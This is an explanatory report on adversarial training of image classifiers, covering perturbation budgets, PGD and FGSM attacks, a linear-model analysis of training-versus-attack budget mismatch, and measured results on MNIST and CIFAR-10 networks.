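# Adversarial training with a fixed perturbation budget, and what happens when the attacker's budget differs

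## What adversarial training does and what the perturbation budget fixes

Adversarial training is a method of making a machine-learning classifier harder to fool. A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and assigns it to one of a fixed set of classes. In ordinary training, an algorithm adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, called weights, until it labels a large set of example images correctly. In adversarial training, an attack program first alters each image in the way that most damages the classifier's answer, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to get the altered images right. Before training begins, the developer sets a limit on the size of these changes, called the perturbation budget and written ε (epsilon). Someone attacking the finished classifier can use a different limit, so this report distinguishes the training budget, ε_train, from the attack budget, ε_attack,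 which limits changes at test time. A budget mismatch occurs when the two differ.

Most of the research concerns neural networks that classify images, because very small changes fool them. An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose so that a classifier gets it wrong. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a strong image classifier of the time, by shifting each pixel of a photograph by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. They attributed this to small changes adding up. A network multiplies thousands of pixel values by weights and sums the results, so an attacker who shifts every pixel in the direction of its weight can change the total a lot while changing each pixel only slightly. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out in the sum.

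### Measuring the size of a change

A computer represents an image as a list of numbers. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers. A change to an image is a list of the same length, δ, and a norm measures its size as a single number. The L∞ norm is the largest absolute entry, so an attacker with an L∞ budget of ε may change every value in the image, but none by more than ε. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the list, and the L1 norm is the sum of its absolute entries. Under an L2 or L1 budget, an attacker can change a few pixels a lot by changing most of the others little or not at all.

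Researchers usually scale pixel values to run from 0 to 1. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the common L∞ budget is 0.3, nearly a third of the full range. The digits tolerate a budget this large because they are almost pure black and white, but photographs need smaller budgets. An 8-bit file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so researchers give budgets for photographs in units of 1/255. The usual L∞ budget is 8/255 (about 0.031) for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. Some papers drop the divisor and write ε = 8. In the other norms, the usual budgets are 0.5 (L2) and 12 (L1) for CIFAR-10, and 3.0 (L2) and 40 (L1) for ImageNet. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) also uses these L2 and L1 values.

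An L∞ budget has no equivalent L2 budget. An attack that shifts all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 stays within the L∞ budget, but its L2 length is about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget of 0.5. An attack that spends the whole L2 budget on one colour value changes it by 0.5, about sixteen times what the L∞ budget allows. Each combination of norm and budget therefore defines a different region around an image. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard of robust networks using budgets from earlier work, which had chosen them so that the correct label should stay the same throughout the region.

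Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly under every change allowed by a stated budget. In *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), the strongest CIFAR-10 network at L∞ 8/255 had 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy. Making a network robust also lowers its clean accuracy. Across the four leaderboard categories that Bunzel examined, the clean accuracy of robust networks averaged 3.5 to 17.5 points below that of ordinarily trained networks of the same or a similar design.

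### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated the goal of adversarial training as one optimisation problem:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights, and E the average over images. L is the loss, a number that is low when the network gives the correct label a high probability. The budget enters the formula only through S, the set of allowed changes δ. For an L∞ budget of ε, S contains every δ whose entries all lie between −ε and +ε.

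In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the allowed change to each input that raises the loss most while the weights stay fixed. The developer's problem is the outer minimization, which adjusts the weights to make the average of these worst-case losses as low as possible. Adjusting the weights can alter which input change is worst, so the attack has to be rerun at each training step.

For a large network nobody can solve the inner problem exactly in reasonable time, and attack algorithms approximate it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes one step:

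x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓ L gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel value rises. FGSM keeps only the signs and moves every value up or down by the full ε. This would be the worst allowed change if the loss were a linear function of the pixels, but in a deep network the loss usually is not linear. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes FGSM as designed for speed rather than for the best possible attack. That speed made adversarial training practical. Goodfellow and colleagues trained an MNIST network on an equal mix of clean and FGSM losses at ε = 0.25, and its error on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Later networks trained this way sometimes failed against attacks with more steps.

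Projected gradient descent (PGD) is an attack with more steps:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The step size α is smaller than ε, and Π is the projection, which returns the image to the allowed region if a step takes it outside. For an L∞ budget, the projection clamps each entry of the change to the range [−ε, ε]. PGD computes a new gradient at every point it reaches, so it can follow curvature in the loss that FGSM's linear approximation ignores.

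Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained CIFAR-10 networks with ε = 8/255, a step size of 2/255 and 10 steps. In each training step, the program draws a batch of 128 images and gives each a random starting change within the budget. For example, a colour value of 100 in the original image can range from 92 to 108. If the random start puts it at 103 and the loss rises with this value, the first PGD step moves it to 105 and the second to 107. The third would move it to 109, but the clamp brings it back to 108. It stays there as long as its gradient keeps the same sign. If changes in the rest of the image flip the sign, the next step moves it to 106. The other 3,071 values move at the same time in the same way. Ten steps of 2 can move a value 20 levels, and the range is only 16 levels wide, so the attack can reach either end from any starting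 point.

After the tenth attack step, the program holds the altered images fixed, computes the network's loss on them with the correct labels, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. Then it draws the next batch. Each training step computes ten gradients for the attack and one for the weights, so it takes roughly eleven times as much computation as an ordinary step. To train with a different budget, a developer changes only the range of the random start and the clamp, and usually the step size.

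In the outer problem, the weight update should use the slope of the maximum loss, but the program uses the slope of the loss at one altered image. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, justifies this substitution when the function is smooth and the altered image really is the worst case. Neither condition holds here, because neural networks have kinks and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged this and relied on experiments, in which the adversarial loss fell steadily during training.

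### What a low adversarial loss guarantees

Because the objective contains a maximum over S, a low value accounts for every change in S, including changes that no existing attack would find. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. If the worst-case loss on an image is below ln 2, about 0.69, the correct label keeps more than half the probability under every allowed change, so no allowed change fools the network on that image. If the worst-case loss averages 0.07 over a set of images, at most about a tenth of them can have a loss as high as 0.69, and the network classifies the others correctly under every change in S.

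The guarantee covers only perturbations in S, so training at 8/255 places no requirement on the network's answer at 9/255. The network may well be robust to somewhat larger perturbations, but only experiments can show how much larger.

It also covers only the training images that went into the average. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained a CIFAR-10 network that fitted its training images fully even under attack but labelled only 47% of attacked test images correctly, a gap of about 50 points. On MNIST the gap was small. Longer training can lower accuracy on attacked test images. Rice and colleagues' network mislabelled 43.2% of attacked CIFAR-10 test images at its best, partway through training, and 51.4% at the end. The attack and the budget stayed the same throughout, and the loss on attacked training images kept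 falling. Stopping early prevented most of the rise in test error.

A developer sees only the loss at the change PGD found, which may be lower than the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues found some evidence that this gap is small. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD.

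*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) found that PGD can still miss many adversarial examples, and traced the failures to its fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. When a network gives the correct label a probability very close to 1, the gradient of cross-entropy becomes so small that computer arithmetic rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. One CIFAR-10 network in the paper's tests kept 79.67% accuracy under an improved PGD that used cross-entropy, but only 40.22% under a set of four attacks.

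That set is AutoAttack, now the standard test. Two of its four attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other using a loss whose gradient doesn't vanish when the network is confident. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that makes the network misclassify the image. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and uses no gradients. An image counts as misclassified if any of the four attacks succeeds. Croce and Hein tested 49 published networks and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one. For 13 of them, it was more than 10 percentage points lower.

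Even AutoAttack can miss adversarial examples, so the robust accuracy it reports is an upper bound on the true value. Computing the true value is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, as Croce and colleagues note, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. Certification methods prove a lower bound, which is often far below the true value.

### One network under growing attack budgets

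For a single trained network, true robust accuracy can only stay level or fall as the attack budget ε_attack grows. Every change of size 4/255 or less is also a change of size 8/255 or less, so if the network classifies an image correctly under every change allowed at 8/255, it also does so under every change allowed at 4/255.

Scionis and colleagues write the same fact as a formula. Let d(x) be the size of the smallest change that fools the network on image x. Robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of images with d(x) > ε. This share equals clean accuracy at ε = 0 and can only fall or stay level as ε grows. When pixel values run from 0 to 1, it can't fall much further after ε = 0.5, because an attacker with that L∞ budget can turn every image into the same flat grey, to which the network can give only one label.

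Measured accuracy under attack can rise with the budget if the attack becomes less effective as the budget grows. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) suggests checking for this, since a larger limit should raise the attack's success rate and an unlimited attack should succeed every time. If either check fails, the attack needs improving, and the measured accuracy is not evidence that the network is robust.

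A network's accuracy can only fall as the attack budget grows, but the ranking of two networks can reverse. Suppose the smallest changes that fool network A on three images are 3, 6 and 12 (in units of 1/255), and those that fool network B are 5, 7 and 9. At an attack budget of 4, B classifies all three images correctly and A classifies two. At 8, each classifies one correctly. At 10, A still classifies one correctly and B none. When Scionis and colleagues varied the L2 attack budget, 17 of their 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places in the ranking. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) warns that a ranking may not hold at an even slightly larger or smaller ε, and reports that 12 of 22 recent conference papers gave results for only one ε.

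Changing the training budget changes the network's weights, and therefore d(x) for every image. We therefore need experiments to find out whether a network trained at 16/255 does better or worse against attacks at 8/255 than one trained at 8/255, because the answer can't be deduced from the nested sets.

### How an attack can differ from the training attack

A threat model is the full set of assumptions a defence makes about its attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides it into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The budget and the norm belong under capabilities. A white-box attacker knows everything about the network, including its weights, and can compute its gradients, as FGSM and PGD require. A black-box attacker has no access to the network's internals, but can use a transfer attack, which involves training a substitute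 network, building adversarial examples against it and trying them on the target. Transfer attacks are usually weaker. The 2017 CIFAR-10 network kept 64.2% accuracy against PGD examples made on a separately trained copy, compared with 50.0% against the same attack made on the network itself. The paper advises developers to assume white-box access, since robustness to a white-box attacker implies robustness to a black-box one, but not the reverse.

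For any given level of knowledge about the network, an attack can still differ from the one used in training in its budget, its algorithm, or the kind of change it makes. An attacker with a different budget keeps the same norm but uses a larger or smaller ε. Using a different algorithm, such as PGD against a network trained on FGSM examples, leaves the allowed set S unchanged. If training had solved the inner problem, the guarantee would still apply on the training images, so a failure on those images shows that training did not solve it. A different kind of change, such as a rotation, a colour shift or a change limited in L1 instead of L∞, can fall outside S even if it looks small to a person.

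Carlini and colleagues do not count a defence as broken when an attack outside its stated threat model succeeds, because its developers never claimed to resist that attack. They still consider such results important, since a defence can do what its developers claimed and be of limited use in practice.

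## A classifier simple enough to solve by hand

Only experiments can show how the training budget changes a deep network, but a few lines of algebra are enough for a linear classifier, which multiplies each input value by a fixed weight and adds up the products. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, described an artificial dataset with one input that predicts the label well and many that each predict it weakly. The training budget determines which of these inputs a linear classifier relies on.

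### The worst-case margin

Suppose each input x belongs to one of two classes, y = +1 or y = −1. The classifier computes a score w·x + b, where w is the list of weights and b is a constant, and predicts the sign of the score. The margin is y(w·x + b), which is positive when the prediction is right and negative when it is wrong.

An attacker who adds δ to the input changes the margin by y(w·δ), which is a sum of terms y·wᵢ·δᵢ. Under an L∞ budget, each δᵢ can take any value from −ε to +ε whatever the others do, so the attacker can minimise each term separately. The lowest value a term can reach is −ε|wᵢ|. Adding these up gives the worst-case margin:

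y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖₁

With weights of 2, −1 and 0.5, for example, an attacker with a budget of 0.1 can lower the margin by at most 0.35. FGSM finds this attack exactly. When Goodfellow and colleagues ran it at ε = 0.25 against a linear classifier trained to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

The formula also gives d(x), the size of the smallest change that fools the classifier. For a correctly classified input, d(x) is the margin divided by ‖w‖₁. For attacks measured in other norms, a different norm of the weights replaces ‖w‖₁. An L2 attacker can lower the margin by ε‖w‖₂, and an L1 attacker by ε times the largest absolute weight. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro, 2025) gives the general condition for an attack to succeed.

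### Epsilon as a penalty on the weights

Adversarial training of a linear classifier needs no attack program, because the developer can put the worst-case margin straight into the loss. The logistic loss of a margin m is log(1 + e^(−m)), so the training objective becomes the average of

log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)))

Large weights now raise the loss by an amount that depends on ε. Statisticians have long used a similar penalty in the Lasso, a standard regression method that adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the training error, which pushes many weights to exactly zero. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, had already proved that a common type of linear classifier with a weight penalty solves a worst-case problem of this kind.

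In *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023), Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues compared L∞ adversarial training with the Lasso on records of 442 diabetes patients, with ten variables each. As the training budget grew, the adversarially trained weights shrank along almost the same paths as the Lasso weights did under a growing penalty. Ribeiro and colleagues also proved that adversarial training sets every weight to zero once the budget is large enough.

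The Lasso adds its penalty to the loss, whereas adversarial training puts the penalty inside the loss, next to the margin. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that when the margin is large, the loss is nearly flat and the adversarial penalty has little effect. According to *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018), it acts much like an ordinary penalty early in training, when margins are small. The coefficients are therefore not interchangeable. Goodfellow and colleagues trained MNIST networks successfully with ε = 0.25, but an ordinary L1 penalty on the first layer with a coefficient of only 0.0025 left the network stuck at over 5% training error.

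### One strong feature and a thousand weak ones

In the dataset of Tsipras and colleagues, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input value is called a feature. The strong feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Each weak feature follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small. The numbers below use 1,000 weak features and η = 0.1.

The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 54% of the time. But averaging all 1,000 cancels most of the noise. The average has a mean of 0.1y and a standard deviation of 1/√1000, or about 0.032. Its mean is more than three standard deviations from zero, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time.

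To take this average, a linear classifier gives each weak feature a weight of 1/1000 and the strong feature none. The absolute weights sum to 1, so an attack with budget ε lowers the margin by exactly ε. Accuracy under attack is

Φ(√1000 · (0.1 − ε))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. A classifier that uses only the strong feature also has weights summing to 1 and loses the same ε. Its margin starts at 1 rather than around 0.1, however, so no attack with a budget below 1 changes any of its answers.

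| Attack budget | Average of weak features | Strong feature alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 95% |
| 0.04 | 97.1% | 95% |
| 0.06 | 89.7% | 95% |
| 0.10 | 50.0% | 95% |
| 0.15 | 5.7% | 95% |

At a budget of 0.10, the attacker can cancel the weak features' signal, and the classifier does no better than chance. With a larger budget, the attacker can make the weak features favor the wrong class. At 0.20, each one has a mean of −0.1y, as if it came from the other class, and their average gives the wrong class 99.9% of the time.

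Tsipras and colleagues proved that, at budgets of 2η or more, any linear or nonlinear classifier with 99% clean accuracy on this dataset has at most 19% robust accuracy. This limit holds for any amount of training data.

### The cost of guessing the budget wrong

Suppose a trainer picks whichever of the two classifiers is more accurate at the training budget. Their accuracies are equal at about ε = 0.048. Below that, the trainer picks the classifier that uses the weak features, and above it, the one that uses the strong feature.

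A trainer who prepares for a budget of 0.04 therefore picks the weak features. If the attacker has a budget of 0.10, accuracy is 50%, when 95% was available. A trainer who prepares for 0.06 picks the strong feature, and if no attack comes, accuracy is 95% instead of 99.9%. Underestimating the attacker's budget by 0.06 lowers accuracy by 45 points, while overestimating it by the same amount lowers accuracy by about 5. This asymmetry also appears in trained networks.

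Training for too large a budget makes the classifier discard information, so it can lose only the accuracy that information provided, which is 4.9 points here. Training for too small a budget can do much more damage because the classifier still relies on inputs that the attacker can reverse. The attacker can reverse all 1,000 at once, so accuracy can fall far below chance.

The strong feature's accuracy determines how unequal the losses are from underestimating and overestimating the attacker. If it matched the label only 70% of the time, the switch would come at a budget of about 0.083. Training for less than that and facing 0.10 would then lose 20 points of accuracy, while training for more and facing no attack would lose 30. Overestimating the attacker sacrifices little accuracy only when the features that survive a large budget are nearly as accurate as those that don't.

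Overestimating the attacker's budget also has a limit. With a training budget above 1, the attacker assumed in training can reverse the strong feature too, so no useful feature remains. The exact limit depends on the loss. For squared error, every weight becomes zero on this dataset at a training budget of 0.9, according to the condition that Ribeiro and colleagues derived.

### When training can mix the features

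Real training can combine the two kinds of feature. If each weak feature keeps its weight of 0.001, the strong feature's weight that gives the highest accuracy at the training budget is about 0.024 for a budget of 0.04 and about 0.037 for 0.06. For budgets of roughly 0.08 and above, the strong feature alone is best.

| Training budget | No attack | Attack at 0.04 | Attack at 0.06 | Attack at 0.10 | Attack at 0.15 |
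|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 (mixture) | >99.9% | 98.9% | 96.1% | 72.7% | 16.8% |
| 0.06 (mixture) | 99.9% | 98.6% | 96.7% | 81.8% | 26.8% |
| 0.10 (strong feature only) | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

The sudden switch at 0.048 is gone, and small errors in the budget now do little harm. A classifier trained for 0.06 that faces no attack loses about a tenth of a point, rather than five. But one trained for 0.04 still loses 22 points against an attack of 0.10, and 78 against 0.15.

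In *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020) found the exact rule for weighting features when every feature is normally distributed with the same variance. The best linear classifier under an L∞ attack with budget ε weights each feature by its mean after moving that mean towards zero by ε. A feature whose mean is within ε of zero gets no weight. If a strong feature has mean 1 and weak ones have mean 0.1, the strong feature gets 10 times the weight of a weak one when there is no attack. At a training budget of 0.04, the weights are 0.96 and 0.06, a ratio of 16 to 1. At 0.09 the ratio is 91 to 1, and at 0.10 the weak features get no weight.

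This rule also explains a way to sabotage adversarial training, analysed by Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022) in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* Someone who can alter the training data shifts every feature slightly towards its correct label. If the shift is 0.05, the weak features appear to have a mean of 0.15. Adversarial training at a budget of 0.05 cancels this shift and produces the same fragile classifier as ordinary training on the original data. The trainer needs a budget of 0.15 to remove the weak features, and Tao and colleagues proved that any smaller budget leaves all of them in use.

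If all the features had the same mean, subtracting ε from each would shrink the weights equally and leave every prediction unchanged, so the training budget matters here only because the means differ. Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024), in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, reached a similar conclusion in a model with separate training and attack budgets. With only one type of feature, the effect of the training budget faded as training data became plentiful. With several types, the effect depended on which features the attacker could change. When the attack mainly changed features irrelevant to the label, a large enough training budget neutralised it. When it changed features that the task needed, error under attack was lowest at one particular training budget, which a developer would have to find by trial.

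### Features in real images

Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a linear classifier that told handwritten 5s from 7s, treating each pixel as a feature. Their rough rule was that a pixel helps under attack only if its average agreement with the label, |E[y·xᵢ]|, is at least ε. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels with almost no correlation with the label, while adversarial training at ε = 0.2 gave none to pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold, and ‖w‖₁ fell from 41.08 to 13.69. On the training images, adversarial training lowered accuracy without an attack from 98.38% to 94.05% and raised accuracy under attack from 13.69% to 76.05%. The paper lists the adversarially trained classifier's test accuracy as 74.65% under attack and 70.05% without, which can't both be right because an attack can't raise accuracy.

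Deep networks don't use single pixels as features, so *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) defines a feature more broadly, as any number computed from the input. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robust if it still correlates after the worst change in a specified set. Robustness therefore depends on the budget, and the weak features above are robust at 0.05 but not at 0.15.

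The effect of an attack also depends on the norm. Under an L2 budget just above 1, an attacker can reverse the strong feature every time by applying the whole budget to one input value. The average of the weak features still gives the right answer about 98% of the time, because the attacker has to spread the budget over 1,000 values. The terms "strong" and "weak" describe how well each feature predicts the label, and only the threat model determines which is safer to rely on.

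There is good evidence that images contain useful features that small changes can destroy. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports that networks trained to use only such features classified medical images well above chance, both when the features were defined by a budget of 4/255 and when the budget was 8/255. Networks trained adversarially at 8/255 had slightly lower clean accuracy than those trained at 4/255, as the model predicts if a larger budget rules out more features.

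The evidence for two sharply separated groups is much weaker. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, trained small networks to reconstruct 100 artificial features, 30 with values scaled up to 6 and 70 with values scaled down to 0.2. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 scaled-down features in all four versions of the experiment. But the thirtyfold gap between the groups was part of the experiment's design, and nothing suggests that images have one. The CIFAR-10 results of Tsipras and colleagues suggest a gradual range instead. Their networks' clean accuracy was 92.20% after ordinary training, and 89.64%, 86.54% and 79.57% after adversarial training at 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. If all the fragile features had failed at one budget, accuracy should have dropped in one step.

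*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates adversarial examples that exploit predictive but fragile features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit irregularities in the network's decision boundary rather than such features. The linear model has no such bugs because its boundary is flat.

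## The 2017 MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks attacked beyond their training budget

The simplest way to study a budget mismatch in a deep network is to train the network, then raise the attack budget without retraining. Mądry and colleagues did this in 2017 with one network for handwritten digits (MNIST) and one for small photographs (CIFAR-10). Once the attack budget exceeded the training budget, the MNIST network's accuracy collapsed almost immediately, while the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy declined gradually.

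### The two networks at their own budgets

The small MNIST network begins with two convolutional layers, which slide small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. The first layer has 32 filters and the second 64, and after each a pooling step keeps only the largest value in every 2-by-2 block. A layer of 1,024 units then combines the results. After ordinary training, this network labelled 99.2% of test digits correctly, but only 6.4% after an FGSM attack. For adversarial training, Mądry and colleagues used PGD with a budget of 0.3 and 40 steps of size 0.01.

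The CIFAR-10 network is a deep residual network, in which each block of layers adds its output to its input. Mądry and colleagues made its layers ten times wider than usual. Ordinary training gave it 95.2% clean accuracy and 3.5% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255. Adversarial training used PGD with a budget of 8/255 and 7 steps of size 2/255.

| Attack on the adversarially trained network | MNIST at 0.3 | CIFAR-10 at 8/255 |
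|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, as many steps as in training | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| Strongest PGD attack | 89.3% | 45.8% |

The strongest attack on the MNIST network took 100 steps and started from 20 random points around each image. The strongest attack on the CIFAR-10 network took 20 steps. Part of the gain from extra steps may come from the fact that an attack of the training length can't always cross the allowed range. On MNIST, 40 steps of 0.01 move a pixel by at most 0.4, but the range is 0.6 wide. On CIFAR-10, seven steps of 2 move a pixel by at most 14, but the range is 16 wide.

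### A cliff and a slope

Mądry and colleagues then plotted each network's accuracy under PGD at a range of attack budgets. Both networks were at least as accurate below their training budgets as at them, as they must be if the attacks work properly. The MNIST network's accuracy dropped sharply just above its training budget of 0.3.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020) tested networks trained in the standard way as baselines for a method of training at larger budgets. The CIFAR-10 baseline is a different residual network, with 50 layers, so it scores higher at 8/255 than the 2017 network. The attack was PGD with 200 steps.

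| Network | No attack | At the training budget | Beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, trained at 0.3 | 98% | 91% | 15% at 0.4 |
| CIFAR-10, trained at 8/255 | 87% | 53% | 18% at 16/255, 1% at 32/255 |

The distance d(x) is the smallest change that fools the network on image x. In the MNIST attacks, d(x) was between 0 and 0.3 for only 7% of test digits and between 0.3 and 0.4 for 76%. The CIFAR-10 values are much more spread out. About 34% of images have a d(x) below 8/255, another 35% between 8/255 and 16/255, and 17% between 16/255 and 32/255. At a budget of 32/255, the network is right less often than a program that gives every image the same label, which would be right 10% of the time at any budget.

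Three attack budgets are too few to rule out a smaller cliff just above 8/255. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, tested an 18-layer residual network, trained with PGD at 8/255, at every whole-number budget from 1/255 to 16/255. They used the two improved versions of PGD from AutoAttack. Every second result appears here:

| Attack budget (in units of 1/255) | Accuracy |
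|---|---|
| 0 | 84.59% |
| 2 | 77.72% |
| 4 | 68.88% |
| 6 | 58.95% |
| 8 | 49.12% |
| 10 | 37.48% |
| 12 | 28.12% |
| 14 | 19.42% |
| 16 | 11.97% |

Each extra 1/255 of perturbation lowers accuracy by 3.4 to 6.4 points. The largest drop comes just past the training budget, between 8/255 and 9/255, but it is not much larger than the drops on either side, which are 5.0 and 5.3 points. Accuracy falls by about 35 points between 0 and the training budget of 8/255, and by 37 points between 8/255 and 16/255.

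On MNIST, raising the attacker's budget by a third, from 0.3 to 0.4, lowered accuracy by 76 points. The same proportional increase on CIFAR-10, from 8/255 to about 10.7/255, lowered the 18-layer network's accuracy by between 12 and 17 points. The contrast between the two datasets therefore remains when the budget grows by the same proportion.

The network is much more robust than an ordinarily trained one, even against attacks far beyond its training budget. Amini and colleagues trained the same design in the ordinary way, and its accuracy fell from 94.36% without an attack to 49.09% at 1/255 and 4.86% at 2/255. The adversarially trained version is more accurate at 16/255 than the ordinary one is at 2/255.

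### Thresholds in the digit network

Mądry and colleagues looked inside the MNIST network to see what adversarial training had produced. They compared an ordinarily trained network with two adversarially trained ones that differed only in their random starting weights. In both adversarially trained networks, the first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, and each of those had a single non-zero weight. Such a filter just multiplies every pixel by a constant α. The layer then subtracts another constant β and replaces negative results with zero, so a pixel of value x produces

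max(0, αx − β)

The output is zero for every pixel darker than β/α, which acts as a threshold. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.35. An attacker with a budget of 0.3 can raise a black background pixel from 0 to 0.3, which is still below the threshold, so the output stays at zero and the change doesn't reach the later layers. With a budget of 0.4, the attacker can raise the pixel to 0.4, and the output becomes 0.05. Most of a digit image is background, so the attacker can do this at hundreds of pixels at once.

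This filter protects white pixels less than black ones. Lowering a white pixel from 1 to 0.7 reduces the filter's output from 0.65 to 0.35, but the output for a black pixel is zero, so the shape of the digit remains visible.

This explains why accuracy barely falls at budgets up to 0.3, but only partly explains why it collapses so soon above that. At a budget of 0.4, the filter in the example still outputs at least 0.25 for a white pixel and at most 0.05 for a black one, so a suitable network could tell them apart. But the trained network's later layers may never have received a nonzero background during training. The training objective rewards a threshold just high enough to block changes of 0.3, with no further benefit from a higher one.

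The sharp drop in accuracy beyond 0.3 comes from the training budget rather than from the digits themselves. If every pixel were exactly black or white, a threshold of 0.5 would recover the original image from any attack with a budget below 0.5. Shaeiri and colleagues analysed a model with two-valued inputs of this kind to estimate which budgets are feasible on MNIST. They also trained a network at 0.4, starting from weights trained at 0.3, and it kept 90% accuracy against attacks at 0.4.

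Thresholds can't fully explain the network's robustness, though. Mądry and colleagues also found that the second layer's filters had become sparse and that the final layer had developed strong biases for and against particular digits, perhaps because some digits are easier to attack and the network had learned to predict them less readily. When the researchers built these features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test image, so the rest of the weights evidently matter too. The researchers didn't shift the thresholds in the trained network to see whether the drop in accuracy moved with them, which would have been the most direct test, so thresholding is a good explanation of the flat part of the curve but only a plausible one of the drop.

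Thresholding cannot protect photographs in the same way, because their colour values are spread over the whole range and many pixels will lie within 1/255 of any threshold. A filter coarse enough to erase an 8/255 change would also erase shading and texture that the network needs. Each image therefore has its own safety margin, which depends on how clearly its content indicates one class, and accuracy declines gradually as the attack budget exceeds the margins of more images. This explanation fits the gradual loss of clean accuracy that Tsipras and colleagues measured as they raised the training budget on CIFAR-10. However, it is an inference from the shape of the curves, and nobody has traced the mechanism through a CIFAR-10 network's weights as Mądry and colleagues did for MNIST.

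### The current record at 8/255

The best network on the RobustBench leaderboard scores 75.28%, almost 30 points above the 2017 CIFAR-10 network's 45.8%, even though the newer network was tested with AutoAttack, which is harder to withstand than 20-step PGD. Bunzel counted 98 networks in this category in July 2026.

Most of the improvement came from scale. The record network builds on one that reached 73.71%, described by Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They still trained with 10-step PGD at 8/255, but on 300 million images from generative models, compared with the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10.

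Amini and colleagues added the last point and a half without further training. Their method, MeanSparse, inserts an operation throughout the trained network. Wherever an internal value is close to its average over the training set, the operation replaces it with that average. Small variations around the average carry little information about the class, but an attacker can use them. Clean accuracy fell only slightly, from 93.68% to 93.63%.

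This operation also hides gradients from an attacker, because a value the network replaces with a constant has zero gradient. Amini and colleagues therefore ran two checks on their 18-layer network. Under Square Attack, which uses no gradients, MeanSparse gave a gain of about 3 points. A version of PGD designed to get around the operation reduced the gain only slightly, from 2.3 to 2.0 points. Most of the improvement in the smaller network thus seems to be real.

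Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, used adversarial training alone to reach 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack, within a third of a percentage point of the record. Their network is a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns which patches to relate to each other. Its clean accuracy of 95.76% was higher than the record network's.

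Papers from 2026 report slightly higher scores, but the scores are harder to compare. In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) replaced the last step of Bartoldson and colleagues' network with one that measures the distance from an image's internal representation to a typical representation of each class. Accuracy rose from 74.1% to 76.4%, but both figures come from a test Wang designed and are not leaderboard scores. Standard attacks don't work on the new network because the typical representations depend partly on the other images in the batch, so Wang's test attacks substitute versions of the network.

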